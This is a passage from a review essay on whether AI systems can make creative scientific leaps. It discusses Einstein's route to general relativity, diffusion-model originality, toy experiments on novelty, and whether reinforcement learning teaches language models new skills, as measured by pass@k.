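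He limits the proposal to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematicians also need abduction, but that they explore formal structures rather than the material world. An AI proof of a famous conjecture therefore does not refute the proposal.

### Answering, doubting and predicting

In his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blames the way people train and test models rather than the models' lack of a body. He says he was an excellent student and then a mediocre researcher, because he could predict what examiners wanted but found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are building the same kind of student by training models to be helpful and compliant, then testing them on difficult questions with known answers. Copernicus, by contrast, proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, which contradicted nearly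 everything in his "training dataset". Wolf argues that even a brilliant move in Go only solves a problem defined by the rules, and that the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent a game as good as Go.

Wolf wrote that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That is now out of date, because the refutation of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. His complaint about incentives still holds, but it gives no reason to think the problem is permanent. If training can make a model agreeable, different training could presumably make it more willing to doubt.

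Doubt alone would not help much, however, since most people who contradict the textbooks are wrong. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) think the hard part is judging which unusual ideas deserve years of work. They point out that good physicists rarely write down how they judge this, so models have little to learn it from.

Shalyt and colleagues also describe a trend in the use of AI in physics, which has moved from finding equations towards prediction alone. Human physics moved, roughly, the other way, from predicting patterns to finding laws and then general principles. Ancient astronomers could forecast eclipses without a theory of gravity, Kepler found equations for the planets' orbits, and Newton explained those equations. Early AI programs such as BACON searched for explicit equations, whereas the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold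 for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict accurately without giving any. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into new solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, and find AI examples of the first two but none of the third.

They attribute this trend to what people chose to build, since accurate predictions are useful immediately. The trend is also less uniform than their account suggests, as their own examples include formulas for particle scattering that language models helped find in 2026. The absence of new principles is stronger evidence, but still weak, because physicists themselves produce very few and language models have been capable of serious research for only a short time.

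### The contradiction between Newton and Maxwell

In 1907, measurements showed almost no error in Newton's theory of gravity, but the theory contradicted special relativity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, so if the Sun vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit at once. Special relativity, which Einstein had built to agree with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, allows no influence to travel faster than light, so the Earth would keep orbiting for about eight minutes.

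Zahavy grants that a model could flag a conflict between Maxwell's equations and Newton's idea of time, much as software flags a bug. He even counts proposing a field theory of gravity modelled on Maxwell's as deduction. He answers that finding a fault is different from finding the right repair. That is true, but a detectable fault weakens his claim that there was no error signal. Shalyt and colleagues suggest using contradictions as such a signal, though so far this is only a proposal. A system would propose temporary axioms, work out their consequences with algebra software, and revise the axioms when they led to a contradiction.

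*The Coherence Principle* (2026) makes a related argument about scoring theories by their agreement with established principles. A score based on the physics of 1900 would have counted against general relativity, but by 1915, after physicists had accepted special relativity, it would have counted in its favour. However, one can only score a theory that somebody has already written down, and recognising a good theory is much easier than thinking of one.

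The contradiction could also be repaired in several ways. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity. It predicted that gravity would not bend light and that Mercury's orbit would drift in the wrong direction. Einstein's 1913 theory also failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and Zahavy lists this among the reasons Einstein abandoned it. The anomaly in the orbit was too small to suggest a new theory, but it could help to choose between existing ones, so a system that generated many candidates could have used it as part of a verifier.

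### Discovery as compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber views discovery as a search for shorter descriptions. One common way to make this precise is to judge a theory T by the length of the theory plus the length of whatever data D it leaves unexplained:

total length = L(T) + L(D given T)

Zahavy objects that Newton's theory left almost nothing to compress. He seems to be right about the measurements alone, because keeping Newton's theory and adding one number for the extra drift in Mercury's orbit would give a far shorter description than introducing the mathematics of curved spacetime.

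A defender of compression can reply that the theories need compressing too. In Newton's physics, a body's inertial mass measures how strongly it resists a push, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments by the physicist Loránd Eötvös had shown that the two agree to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory doesn't explain why. General relativity explains the agreement and correctly predicts the drift in Mercury's orbit without an extra number.

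Zahavy answers that this simplicity became visible only afterwards. Einstein went through wrong equations and much harder mathematics to reach the theory, so a system that required a shorter description at every step would probably have ended up with Vulcan. This is a good objection to a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but a search can also keep candidates that don't yet shorten the description for a long time and judge them at the end. The obstacle is then the amount of computation the search needs, as it was for the span argument, and nobody has measured that amount for general relativity.

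### Whether the leap needs a body

The falling observer's experience follows from Newton's theory in a few lines. Let x be the height of a dropped object. If its two masses are equal, they cancel and its acceleration is

x″ = −g

An observer who falls from rest drops by ½gt² in time t, so the object's height relative to the observer changes as

y = x + ½gt², and therefore y″ = x″ + g = 0

The object floats, or drifts at constant speed. A language model can do this calculation without ever having fallen.

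Einstein added the claim that the same holds for light, clocks and everything else in physics. Imagining the fall may well have prompted him to make this generalisation, but it goes far beyond anything he could have felt. In a lift three metres wide, the Earth's gravity bends a beam of light by less than the width of a proton. Training on ordinary video would not lead a world model to include such a small effect either.

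Several replies to Zahavy in August 2026 point out that a single case cannot show that bodily simulation is necessary. In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) accepts that bodily experience can lead to new hypotheses but denies that every hypothesis needs it. His counterexample is *identity abduction*, the guess that two structures from different fields are the same. In July 2026 he showed the language model Claude Fable 5 a diagram of a theory about the lasting traces of gravitational waves and asked it to search for similar-looking images. The model identified a resemblance to maps that astronomers use to infer the distribution of matter from distorted images of galaxies. It proposed that the mathematics was equivalent, and subsequent calculations supported this.

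This evidence is interesting but limited. Farmer chose the search strategy, the proposal was checked in the same workflow that produced it, and he does not claim that the correspondence is new. His account also excludes hypotheses about causes and mechanisms. He has designed a test with 30 diagrams, some deliberately misleading, but has not yet published results.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use Max Planck as a counterexample to the claim that finding a new premise requires a body. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete amounts, E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. He reached this idea through mathematics rather than by imagining a bodily experience. Balani and Panda think he had to propose it because classical physics predicted infinite energy. That is doubtful, since Planck was mainly trying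 to justify a formula he had fitted to new measurements. The example still counts against the need for a body, but it also shows that ordinary data can prompt a new premise.

A writer named Zheng-Xin replies to this argument by pointing out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a massless spin-2 particle carries gravity, and deduced most of the rest. An axiom in one theory can therefore be a consequence of another. This route was not available in 1911, however, because quantum field theory did not yet exist. Feynman also knew which equations he was looking for.

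Balani and Panda nevertheless agree with Zahavy that language models cannot make the leap. They think a system abandons a rule only if its errors carry a physical penalty that grows with their size. A model with fixed weights uses no more energy to write a false sentence than a true one. But reinforcement learning already penalizes errors by changing the weights, and Balani and Panda do not show why the penalty has to be physical.

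### Giving up the obvious answer

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested one part of the leap directly. They gave 14 language models small mathematical structures with a missing piece. In the simplest puzzle, the model has to supply a hidden set and an operation on it. Applying the operation twice must return every element to where it started, and one particular element must stay fixed. The obvious answer is a set with one element, which the operation leaves unchanged. The researchers then ruled out this answer by requiring the operation to change something, and they limited the set to at most three elements. Only one structure meets all these conditions, with one fixed element and two that swap places.

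Three commercial models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 attempts without the extra requirements, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 attempts with them. Across all the models and puzzles, the obvious answer appeared only once in 13,300 attempts when the requirements excluded it. But two older models that answered without first writing out their reasoning still broke a rule almost every time, even though they avoided the obvious answer.

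The results are evidence against the idea that language models always produce the most natural continuation. But Shi and colleagues supplied the requirements and the form of the answer, so no model had to work out that the obvious answer was wrong or what to require instead. That makes the task closer to Einstein's work after 1912 than to his idea of 1907.

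## Experiments on small models whose training data are fully known

Shi and colleagues tested commercial language models, and nobody outside the companies that make such models knows everything in the training data. An idea that looks original may come from an obscure web page. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues point out in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) that researchers therefore disagree about whether language models' research ideas are new or merely reworded.

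With a small model, researchers can choose every training example. They can compare the model's outputs with the whole training set and count how many are new. They can also change one feature of the model, train it again and see whether it still produces new outputs.

### Why image generators do not simply copy

Many image generators are *diffusion models*, neural networks trained to estimate a clean picture from a copy with random noise added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it little by little.

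For a finite training set, we can write down the best possible estimate. In simplified form, it is a weighted average of the training pictures xᵢ:

estimate = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, where wᵢ ∝ e^(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the noisy picture and the i-th training picture, and σ is the amount of noise. Suppose the squared distances to two training pictures differ by 2. When σ is 10, the nearer picture has only 1% more weight than the other. When σ is 0.3, it has about 67,000 times as much. The estimate also pulls the noisy picture towards the nearer one, which increases the difference further. The process therefore ends with an exact copy of a training picture. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) shows that a diffusion model can be original only if it fails to learn the estimate it is trained to make.

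They trace this failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common design for images. The first is *locality*, which means that the network's estimate for each pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood around it. The second is *equivariance*, which means that the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output. Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of training pictures. Locality alone would let the left half of a new picture follow one training picture and the right half another, but each patch would have to stay in its original position. With both, any patch can go anywhere if it fits its surroundings.

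Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. A network with 3-by-3 neighbourhoods can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel matches the majority of the nine pixels centred on it. A lone white pixel on a black background fails this test, but stripes two pixels wide pass. On a 32-by-32 grid, dividing the columns into 16 adjacent pairs and colouring each pair black or white already gives 65,536 acceptable pictures.

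The theory also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks. The formula uses only the training pictures and the neighbourhood size at each stage, which they measured in the networks. The median r² between the two sets of outputs, where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the collection of small pictures. The formula also reproduced trousers with three legs. Late in the process the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of a garment can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs the rest already has.

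Many generators have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such network, the median agreement fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a formula that only copies. The network often seemed to form a recognisable object from the mosaic the formula predicted, and the theory does not explain how.

This is combinational creativity in a very literal form: the network joins pieces of old pictures and doesn't need to recognise what they show. The theory also doesn't explain why the results are often good. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained slightly different networks on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard network, which shrinks the picture three times before enlarging it again, produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version with four shrinking steps mostly copied the training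 photographs, and one with two produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, which limits how much the network can represent, blurred the faces even though the neighbourhoods stayed the same size.

Levine and Weiss conclude that neither locality nor the data alone explains the novelty. The network's built-in restrictions have to suit the kind of picture it is supposed to make. In their experiment, the useful restrictions came from a standard design that engineers had already found to work on faces, so the engineers deserve some of the credit for the new faces.

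Image generators, unlike networks that classify images, cannot memorise their training set and still do well on new cases. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that researchers should study what a diffusion model learns before it starts to memorise.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Recombining meaningful parts is harder than rearranging patches. An example is drawing a blue square after seeing only red circles, red squares and blue circles. Researchers call this ability *compositional generalisation*, and several experiments in 2026 measured how it depends on the training data.

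*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) used four shapes and eight colours, giving 32 possible combinations, and training sets of 5,000 to 15,000 pictures. Showing the model more of the combinations helped more than showing it more pictures of each. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that performance dropped sharply when more than half of the combinations were missing from training, and a larger training set alone did not prevent this. The models seem to learn that parts can be recombined by seeing them in many different combinations.

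*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that standard diffusion models struggle to combine separately learned distributions when the desired combination lies outside what those distributions cover. The finding is limited to standard diffusion models, and designs that represent objects separately may do better.

Some apparent successes are also doubtful. Adding 2 and then 3 gives the same result as adding 3 and then 2, so a model can pass a test on a "new" sequence of operations that is equivalent to one in its training data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), which studied such sequences in the kind of network behind language models, concludes that many positive results for models that answer directly may come from the design of the tests. Performance also fell as the test sequences became less like the training sequences, even for models that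 worked step by step.

### Averaging out mistakes

A model can outperform the people it learned from without combining anything in a new way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to continue records of chess games from the website Lichess. The records included moves and final results, but no board, rules or player ratings. The researchers trained each network only on games between players rated below a certain level.

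The networks that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. Under the common Elo formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95% of the points. A third network, which learned from players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players.

The first two networks reached these ratings only at a temperature close to zero, where the program nearly always plays the move the network gives the highest probability. Suppose that weak players find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise choose among twelve bad moves, each 5% of the time. A network that imitates them exactly will also choose a bad move 60% of the time. But the best move is the most common single choice, so a program that always picks the most likely move plays it every time. Even a temperature of one half, which squares the probabilities before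 rescaling them, raises the share of good moves from 40% to 84%.

Low temperature thus works like a majority vote among the players. It helps most when their mistakes differ, because a mistake most of them share wins the vote. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third network failed. In positions common enough to measure, the moves of players rated up to 1,500 varied less than those of the weaker groups.

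The network plays better but shows no sign of a new idea. Almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new, so the network has to generalise and does produce new games. This is at most a modest form of Boden's exploratory creativity, since the advantage comes from avoiding blunders. Zhang and colleagues write that their result is not evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise. Unlike superhuman game systems, this network could not learn from the results of its own games.

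Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model can surpass the experts it learns from. They trained models on text that simulated experts wrote about a world of fictional people and places. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, a model learned more than 80% of the facts. Even when experts shared misconceptions, a model could become nearly perfect if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

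The third way comes closer to a creative leap. The researchers asked questions that required two facts no single expert knew together. For example, a question might ask where a company's founder was born when one expert knew who the founder was and another knew the founder's birthplace. The model had learned almost all the individual facts, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. This is combinational, since it joins facts that no source had joined, but the question already specifies which connection to look for. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

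### Planning a connection in advance

Nagarajan and colleagues removed the question and had models find connections by themselves. They were inspired by wordplay, such as the joke that spies wear sneakers. Whoever invents this joke must think of "sneakers" before writing the set-up, even though the word comes last.

In the simplest of the four tasks, the model learns a hidden network of parents and children, represented by meaningless symbols. Each training example lists two children followed by the parent they share, and the model then has to produce new examples of the same kind. In the second task, it has to produce triangles, which are sets of three symbols that are all connected to each other. These two tasks imitate combinational creativity. The other two imitate exploratory creativity, such as designing a puzzle. In these, the model must write a scrambled list of links that can be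 rearranged into a single circle or line. A list counts as new only if its links are scrambled in a new way, so changing the names of the symbols is not enough.

The score for all four tasks is

distinct outputs that are valid and absent from the training data / all outputs

If 600 of a model's 1,000 outputs are copies, 100 are invalid and the other 300 include only 200 different ones, the model scores 0.2.

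Ordinary language-model training did poorly. In the family task, the model predicts the parent after seeing both children, so it only has to look up the parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Once the model has learned the shortcut, training no longer pushes it to learn to choose the parent first. Instead, it must learn which children are siblings to predict the second child from the first. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but nearly 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings. The model therefore needs far more examples, and with too few it mostly repeats what it has seen.

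*Multi-token training* removes the shortcut by making the model predict all the symbols at once, without showing it the correct earlier ones. In a Google model with two billion weights, this raised the score nearly fivefold on the family and triangle tasks. The gain was small or absent in a much smaller model of the same general kind. At that smaller size, however, a diffusion model for text, which also learns whole sequences, did up to five times better than next-token training. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the difference to shrink as the training set grows, so the experiment shows that next-token training is an inefficient way to learn such connections, not that it can never learn them.

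The way a program introduces randomness also matters. Always choosing the most likely move helps in chess, where the aim is to find a good move, but a model that always makes the same choice cannot produce varied ideas. People usually address this by raising the temperature, which adds randomness to the choice of each symbol. Nagarajan and colleagues instead attached a random string to the start of every training example and gave the trained model new random strings. It then produced varied and original outputs even when it always chose the most likely next symbol. In the two-billion-weight model, raising the temperature without these strings achieved almost nothing.

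They do not fully understand why the strings help. Early randomness may let the model commit to a single plan instead of keeping many open while it writes. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) used the same four tasks and found that temperature worked better when combined with a second control, which favours or avoids the predictions of a simpler component of the model. Favouring those predictions helped on the family and triangle tasks, while avoiding them helped on the other two.

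These outputs go beyond the training data only in the weakest of the three senses. A new pair of siblings follows the same rule as the training pairs and is no less probable under the distribution that generated them. Nagarajan and colleagues left transformational creativity out of their study.

### Novelty against usefulness

A new output can be useless, but Nagarajan and colleagues scored all valid outputs as equally good. Schapiro and colleagues, who compared 35 language models with people, also trained small models from scratch to study degrees of novelty and usefulness. They built an artificial world of 17,576 concepts, named AAA to ZZZ, joined by 52,728 random links, each with one of 26 labels. In a typical problem, the model had to find a path between two concepts that used certain labels and avoided others.

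The training data included every link, but the test used pairs of concepts that never appeared as start and end points in training. The test paths were up to six links long, with up to five restrictions on the labels.

Schapiro and colleagues compared models with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights, and found a trade-off between novelty and usefulness at all three sizes. Distant connections may be less reliable partly because each additional link is another chance for error. If a model recalls each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets a two-link path right about 90% of the time, but a six-link path only about 74% of the time. Better recall raises both figures, but the longer path remains less reliable.

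The same tension appears in ordinary language models. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested one on a standard psychological task, thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. The more original its answers were, the less useful they tended to be (correlation −0.49). Adjusting the model's weights to favour originality made its answers less useful on average. A combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness rose by 15%, but the increase could easily have been due to chance.

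A trade-off between novelty and usefulness does not by itself impose a ceiling. A larger model may still give more useful answers at the same level of novelty, even if its answers become less useful as they become more novel. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that models could also criticise and revise their own answers. In an earlier study, this improved results on open-ended tasks by up to 25% without further training.

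### What toy tasks cannot show about large models

Nagarajan and colleagues consider failure on a simple task more informative than success, because a method that fails there will also fail on harder tasks. This is reasonable if everything else stays the same, but large models differ from small ones in more than size. They can write out their reasoning, which made a big difference in the experiment by Abreu and colleagues. Many are also trained with reinforcement learning, which none of these four lines of work tested.

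Evidence from large models is mixed. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found that models with more general ability also did better on Schapiro and colleagues' test of association, analogy and blending, with a correlation of 0.61. The correlation between general ability and proposing scientific ideas was only 0.18. *CreativeBench* (2026), a set of difficult problems, found that larger models improved more at combination than at exploration, and suggests that scaling can strengthen a model's tendency toward routine solutions. So a trade-off that 100-million-weight models could not escape is weak evidence about what far larger models can do, but size does not seem to help equally with every kind of creativity.

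Toy tasks also leave out the abstraction that made blending so hard in Schapiro and colleagues' main test, because researchers supply every concept and link in the artificial worlds. In that test, the 35 models found a description that fitted both things only 43% of the time on average. Once they had a valid description, they produced a coherent new concept 97% of the time.

None of the four studies shows transformational creativity, and the scoring in the toy tasks would give no credit for it. The researchers decide in advance what counts as a valid output. This makes novelty easy to measure, but a model trained to produce triangles would score zero if it began to produce a more interesting structure instead.

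## Whether reinforcement learning teaches skills the base model lacked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is about as closed-ended as training can get. The model is given its problems, and a verifier determines which answers are rewarded. This method has also driven much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. If it only does the latter, any new idea in a model's answers was already within reach of the base model, which had only learned to predict text.

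Several results fit the more sceptical view, that reinforcement learning mostly draws out skills the base model already had. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on eight mathematics problems, and its score on a standard test rose by 30 percentage points. Eight problems cannot teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the skill. A Llama model whose earlier training included less mathematical text gained only 11 points.

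Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a model with four billion parameters on mathematics problems alone, and its score on a programming test rose from 59% to 83%. Another copy, trained on ordinary conversation with rewards from a model of human preferences, reached 82%. Since such different kinds of training led to nearly the same score, the model probably had the programming skill already. The copies differed much more in open-ended conversation, where the one trained on mathematics won 30% of comparisons with a reference system and the other won 61%.

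### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test of the sceptical view is to compare pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. A single attempt mostly measures reliability, while hundreds of attempts give a better idea of which solutions the model has a realistic chance of producing. As k grows, the base model should catch up if training only improved reliability, but not if it added abilities.

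Making exactly k attempts at each problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. A test's score is the average over its problems.

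Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 1%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to zero.

| | A | B | pass@1 | pass@18 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 51% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is about eight times as likely as the base model to succeed on the first attempt. The base model overtakes it at the 18th attempt and eventually solves both problems, while the trained model never solves more than one.

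### Evidence that the base model catches up

Real models often behave like this. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on six mathematics tests, ranging from school word problems to competition questions. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the largest base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Programming problems and questions about images showed the same pattern.

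The gap also grew during training. On problems not used in training, 450 steps of reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10% to 28%, while its pass@256 fell from 69% to 64%. After 150 steps, pass@256 had barely changed. Six training algorithms left pass@256 within about two points of the base model's score. There is therefore stronger evidence that training failed to expand the set of problems the model could solve than that training always shrinks that set.

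In hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 very hard word problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. On a 30-question competition, the trained model solved 19 questions, all among the 23 that the base model solved. For two of the questions, the researchers also measured how likely the base model was to write solutions like the trained model's, and found that it was quite likely. Two questions are a very small sample, but neither showed signs of a new style of reasoning.

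They think reinforcement learning works differently for language models than for games because of where training starts. A Go program can begin with random moves and still win some games against itself. Random text almost never solves a mathematics problem, so a language model has to start from the patterns it learned from human writing. Attempts that depart far from those patterns are usually nonsense and get no reward, so training pushes the model back towards familiar reasoning.

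### The theoretical version

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, analyse an idealised form of this training. Suppose that training changes the base model's probabilities q as little as possible while raising the reward. For a given problem, the probability of an answer y becomes

new probability = q(y) · e^(β·R(y)) / Z

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β is the strength of the training, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, which is the exploration barrier in Avestimehr and colleagues' model. Training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so an ingenious solution stays as rare relative to a routine one as it was before.

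However, the formula leaves much more room for new abilities than the word "leash" suggests. If one answer in 10,000 is correct before training and e^β is 1,000, about one in 11 is correct afterwards. The effective support has grown a lot, even though the literal support is unchanged. In this idealised form, pass@k can never fall.

Real training differs in two important ways. The model learns only from the attempts it makes, and with eight attempts per problem, a success that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear in about one of every 1,250 groups of eight. The model also uses the same weights for every problem, so a change that improves its answers to many problems can worsen its answers to a few. These shared weights could explain the losses that Yue and colleagues observed.

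### Training for longer

The training runs may have been too short. In 2025, researchers, several of them at NVIDIA, presented ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, as a way to expand what a model can reason about. They applied it to a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions.

Long runs are hard to keep stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one in which the model's programming score suddenly collapsed. The remedy was to restart the optimiser and replace the reference model, which serves as the anchor, with a more recent copy of the model being trained. Replacing the anchor also loosens the theoretical limit on how far training can change the model. In the simple example given earlier, a fixed anchor limited any change in the odds between two answers to a factor of about 7.4. Moving the anchor twice would raise that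 limit to about 400.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested how much ProRL expanded the range of questions a model could solve. They gave the starting model and the trained one thousands of attempts at each of 3,404 questions. The later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Losses exceeded gains in all eight pairs of models they compared. Some differences were small, such as 16 gains against 23 losses, and could be due to chance, since even the same model would solve a slightly different set if tested twice.

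The results for single tasks are more informative than the totals:

- *Dice problems*: the starting model solved none within four attempts but all of them within 8,192. ProRL solved all of them within 32.
- *Graph colouring*, in which linked points of a network must get different colours: on networks of 20 points, ProRL solved 88% at the first attempt. The starting model solved none at the first attempt and 90% within 4,096.
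- *Counting legs*: ProRL led by 28% to 4% at the first attempt, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model led by 40% to 30%.
- *Boxnet*, a puzzle whose answer must follow a strict data format: ProRL still led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts.

The dice skill seems new if the starting model gets only four attempts, but not if it gets 8,192. Raising the success rate from one in thousands of attempts to one in a few still makes an enormous difference to someone who wants an answer. Some of the apparent gains may also come from formatting. The starting model often wrote usable answers in a form that the verifier rejected, so Wu and colleagues had to make the checking more lenient to compare the models fairly.

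### New skills from old steps

The best evidence for new abilities comes from multi-step tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, created four unfamiliar kinds of arithmetic. In one, based on the Enigma cipher machine, each element is three letters, and combining two elements adds their letters position by position, wrapping from Z to A. For example, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The others used Rubik's Cube moves, knitting instructions and encrypted steps along a line.

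The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion weights on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. After training, the models solved 22.6% of the chains they had failed in all 128 attempts before training, counting a chain as solved if at least one attempt in eight succeeded. The average success rate on these chains was about 60%.

Wang and colleagues explain this by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time gets five in a row right with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The measured success rates on whole chains tended to follow the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

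Whether this is a new ability again depends on the number of attempts allowed. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Judged by the larger of Yue and colleagues' budgets, the base model probably already had the ability, though this argument no longer holds for longer chains.

| Steps in the chain | Attempts needed on average, 30% per step | Attempts needed on average, 70% per step |
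|---|---|---|
| 5 | 410 | 6 |
| 10 | 170,000 | 35 |
| 20 | 29 billion | 1,250 |

In the last row, training has made a hopeless task feasible without teaching the model any new kind of step. Both sides can therefore be right. Reinforcement learning may only make existing steps more reliable, but that can still give a model abilities it lacked in practice.

### Whether combining is itself a skill

The calculation assumes that a model that can do each step will also put the steps together. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues studied whether a model that can compute f(x) and g(x) learns to compute f(g(x)). They concluded that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

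*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for arithmetic in finite fields, number systems with only finitely many elements. The models practised chains of three to five problems. Those that had earlier imitated worked chains of two problems improved substantially, but those that had seen only single problems did not improve at all, although they could solve the individual problems. The ability to combine steps may therefore be one of the skills a model needs beforehand. This could explain why Wang and colleagues' models succeeded without training on chains, since they were general language models and had presumably read many multi-step calculations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but that practising those skills separately may not be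 enough for combined tasks.

Once a model has begun to combine steps, practice seems to help it with harder combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of mathematics problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. A model with four billion parameters then scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78%, compared with 58% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

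The combinations can also differ in structure from those in training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied models playing Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The expression (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) splits the calculation evenly between two halves, while 3 × (5 + (7 − 2)) puts almost all of it on the right. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than in training and produce expressions with new shapes. They learned the balanced shapes first and still did poorly on the right-heavy ones. This may be because a model generating from left to right has to write the 3 before it has worked out the rest.

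The models show a modest form of combinational creativity, because they use familiar operations in arrangements they have not practised. The rules of the task still determine which operations exist and what counts as success.

### Help with problems the model never solves

In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a little teaching. The researchers gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem, chose ten problems it had rarely solved and ten it had never solved, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning on problems chosen to suit the model's current level. They repeated this cycle three times.

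Across five models with seven or eight billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas it fell by half a point with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. Only 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were, so the models could solve more problems overall with the same number of attempts.

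Part of the improvement, however, comes from the teacher model. Yue and colleagues had already found that a small model's pass@k rises at every k when it imitates a stronger model's solutions. Wu and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning, using the same base model and the same collection of problems. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 41% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 36% for the imitating model. With 256 attempts, the imitating model solved 67%, compared with 55% for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

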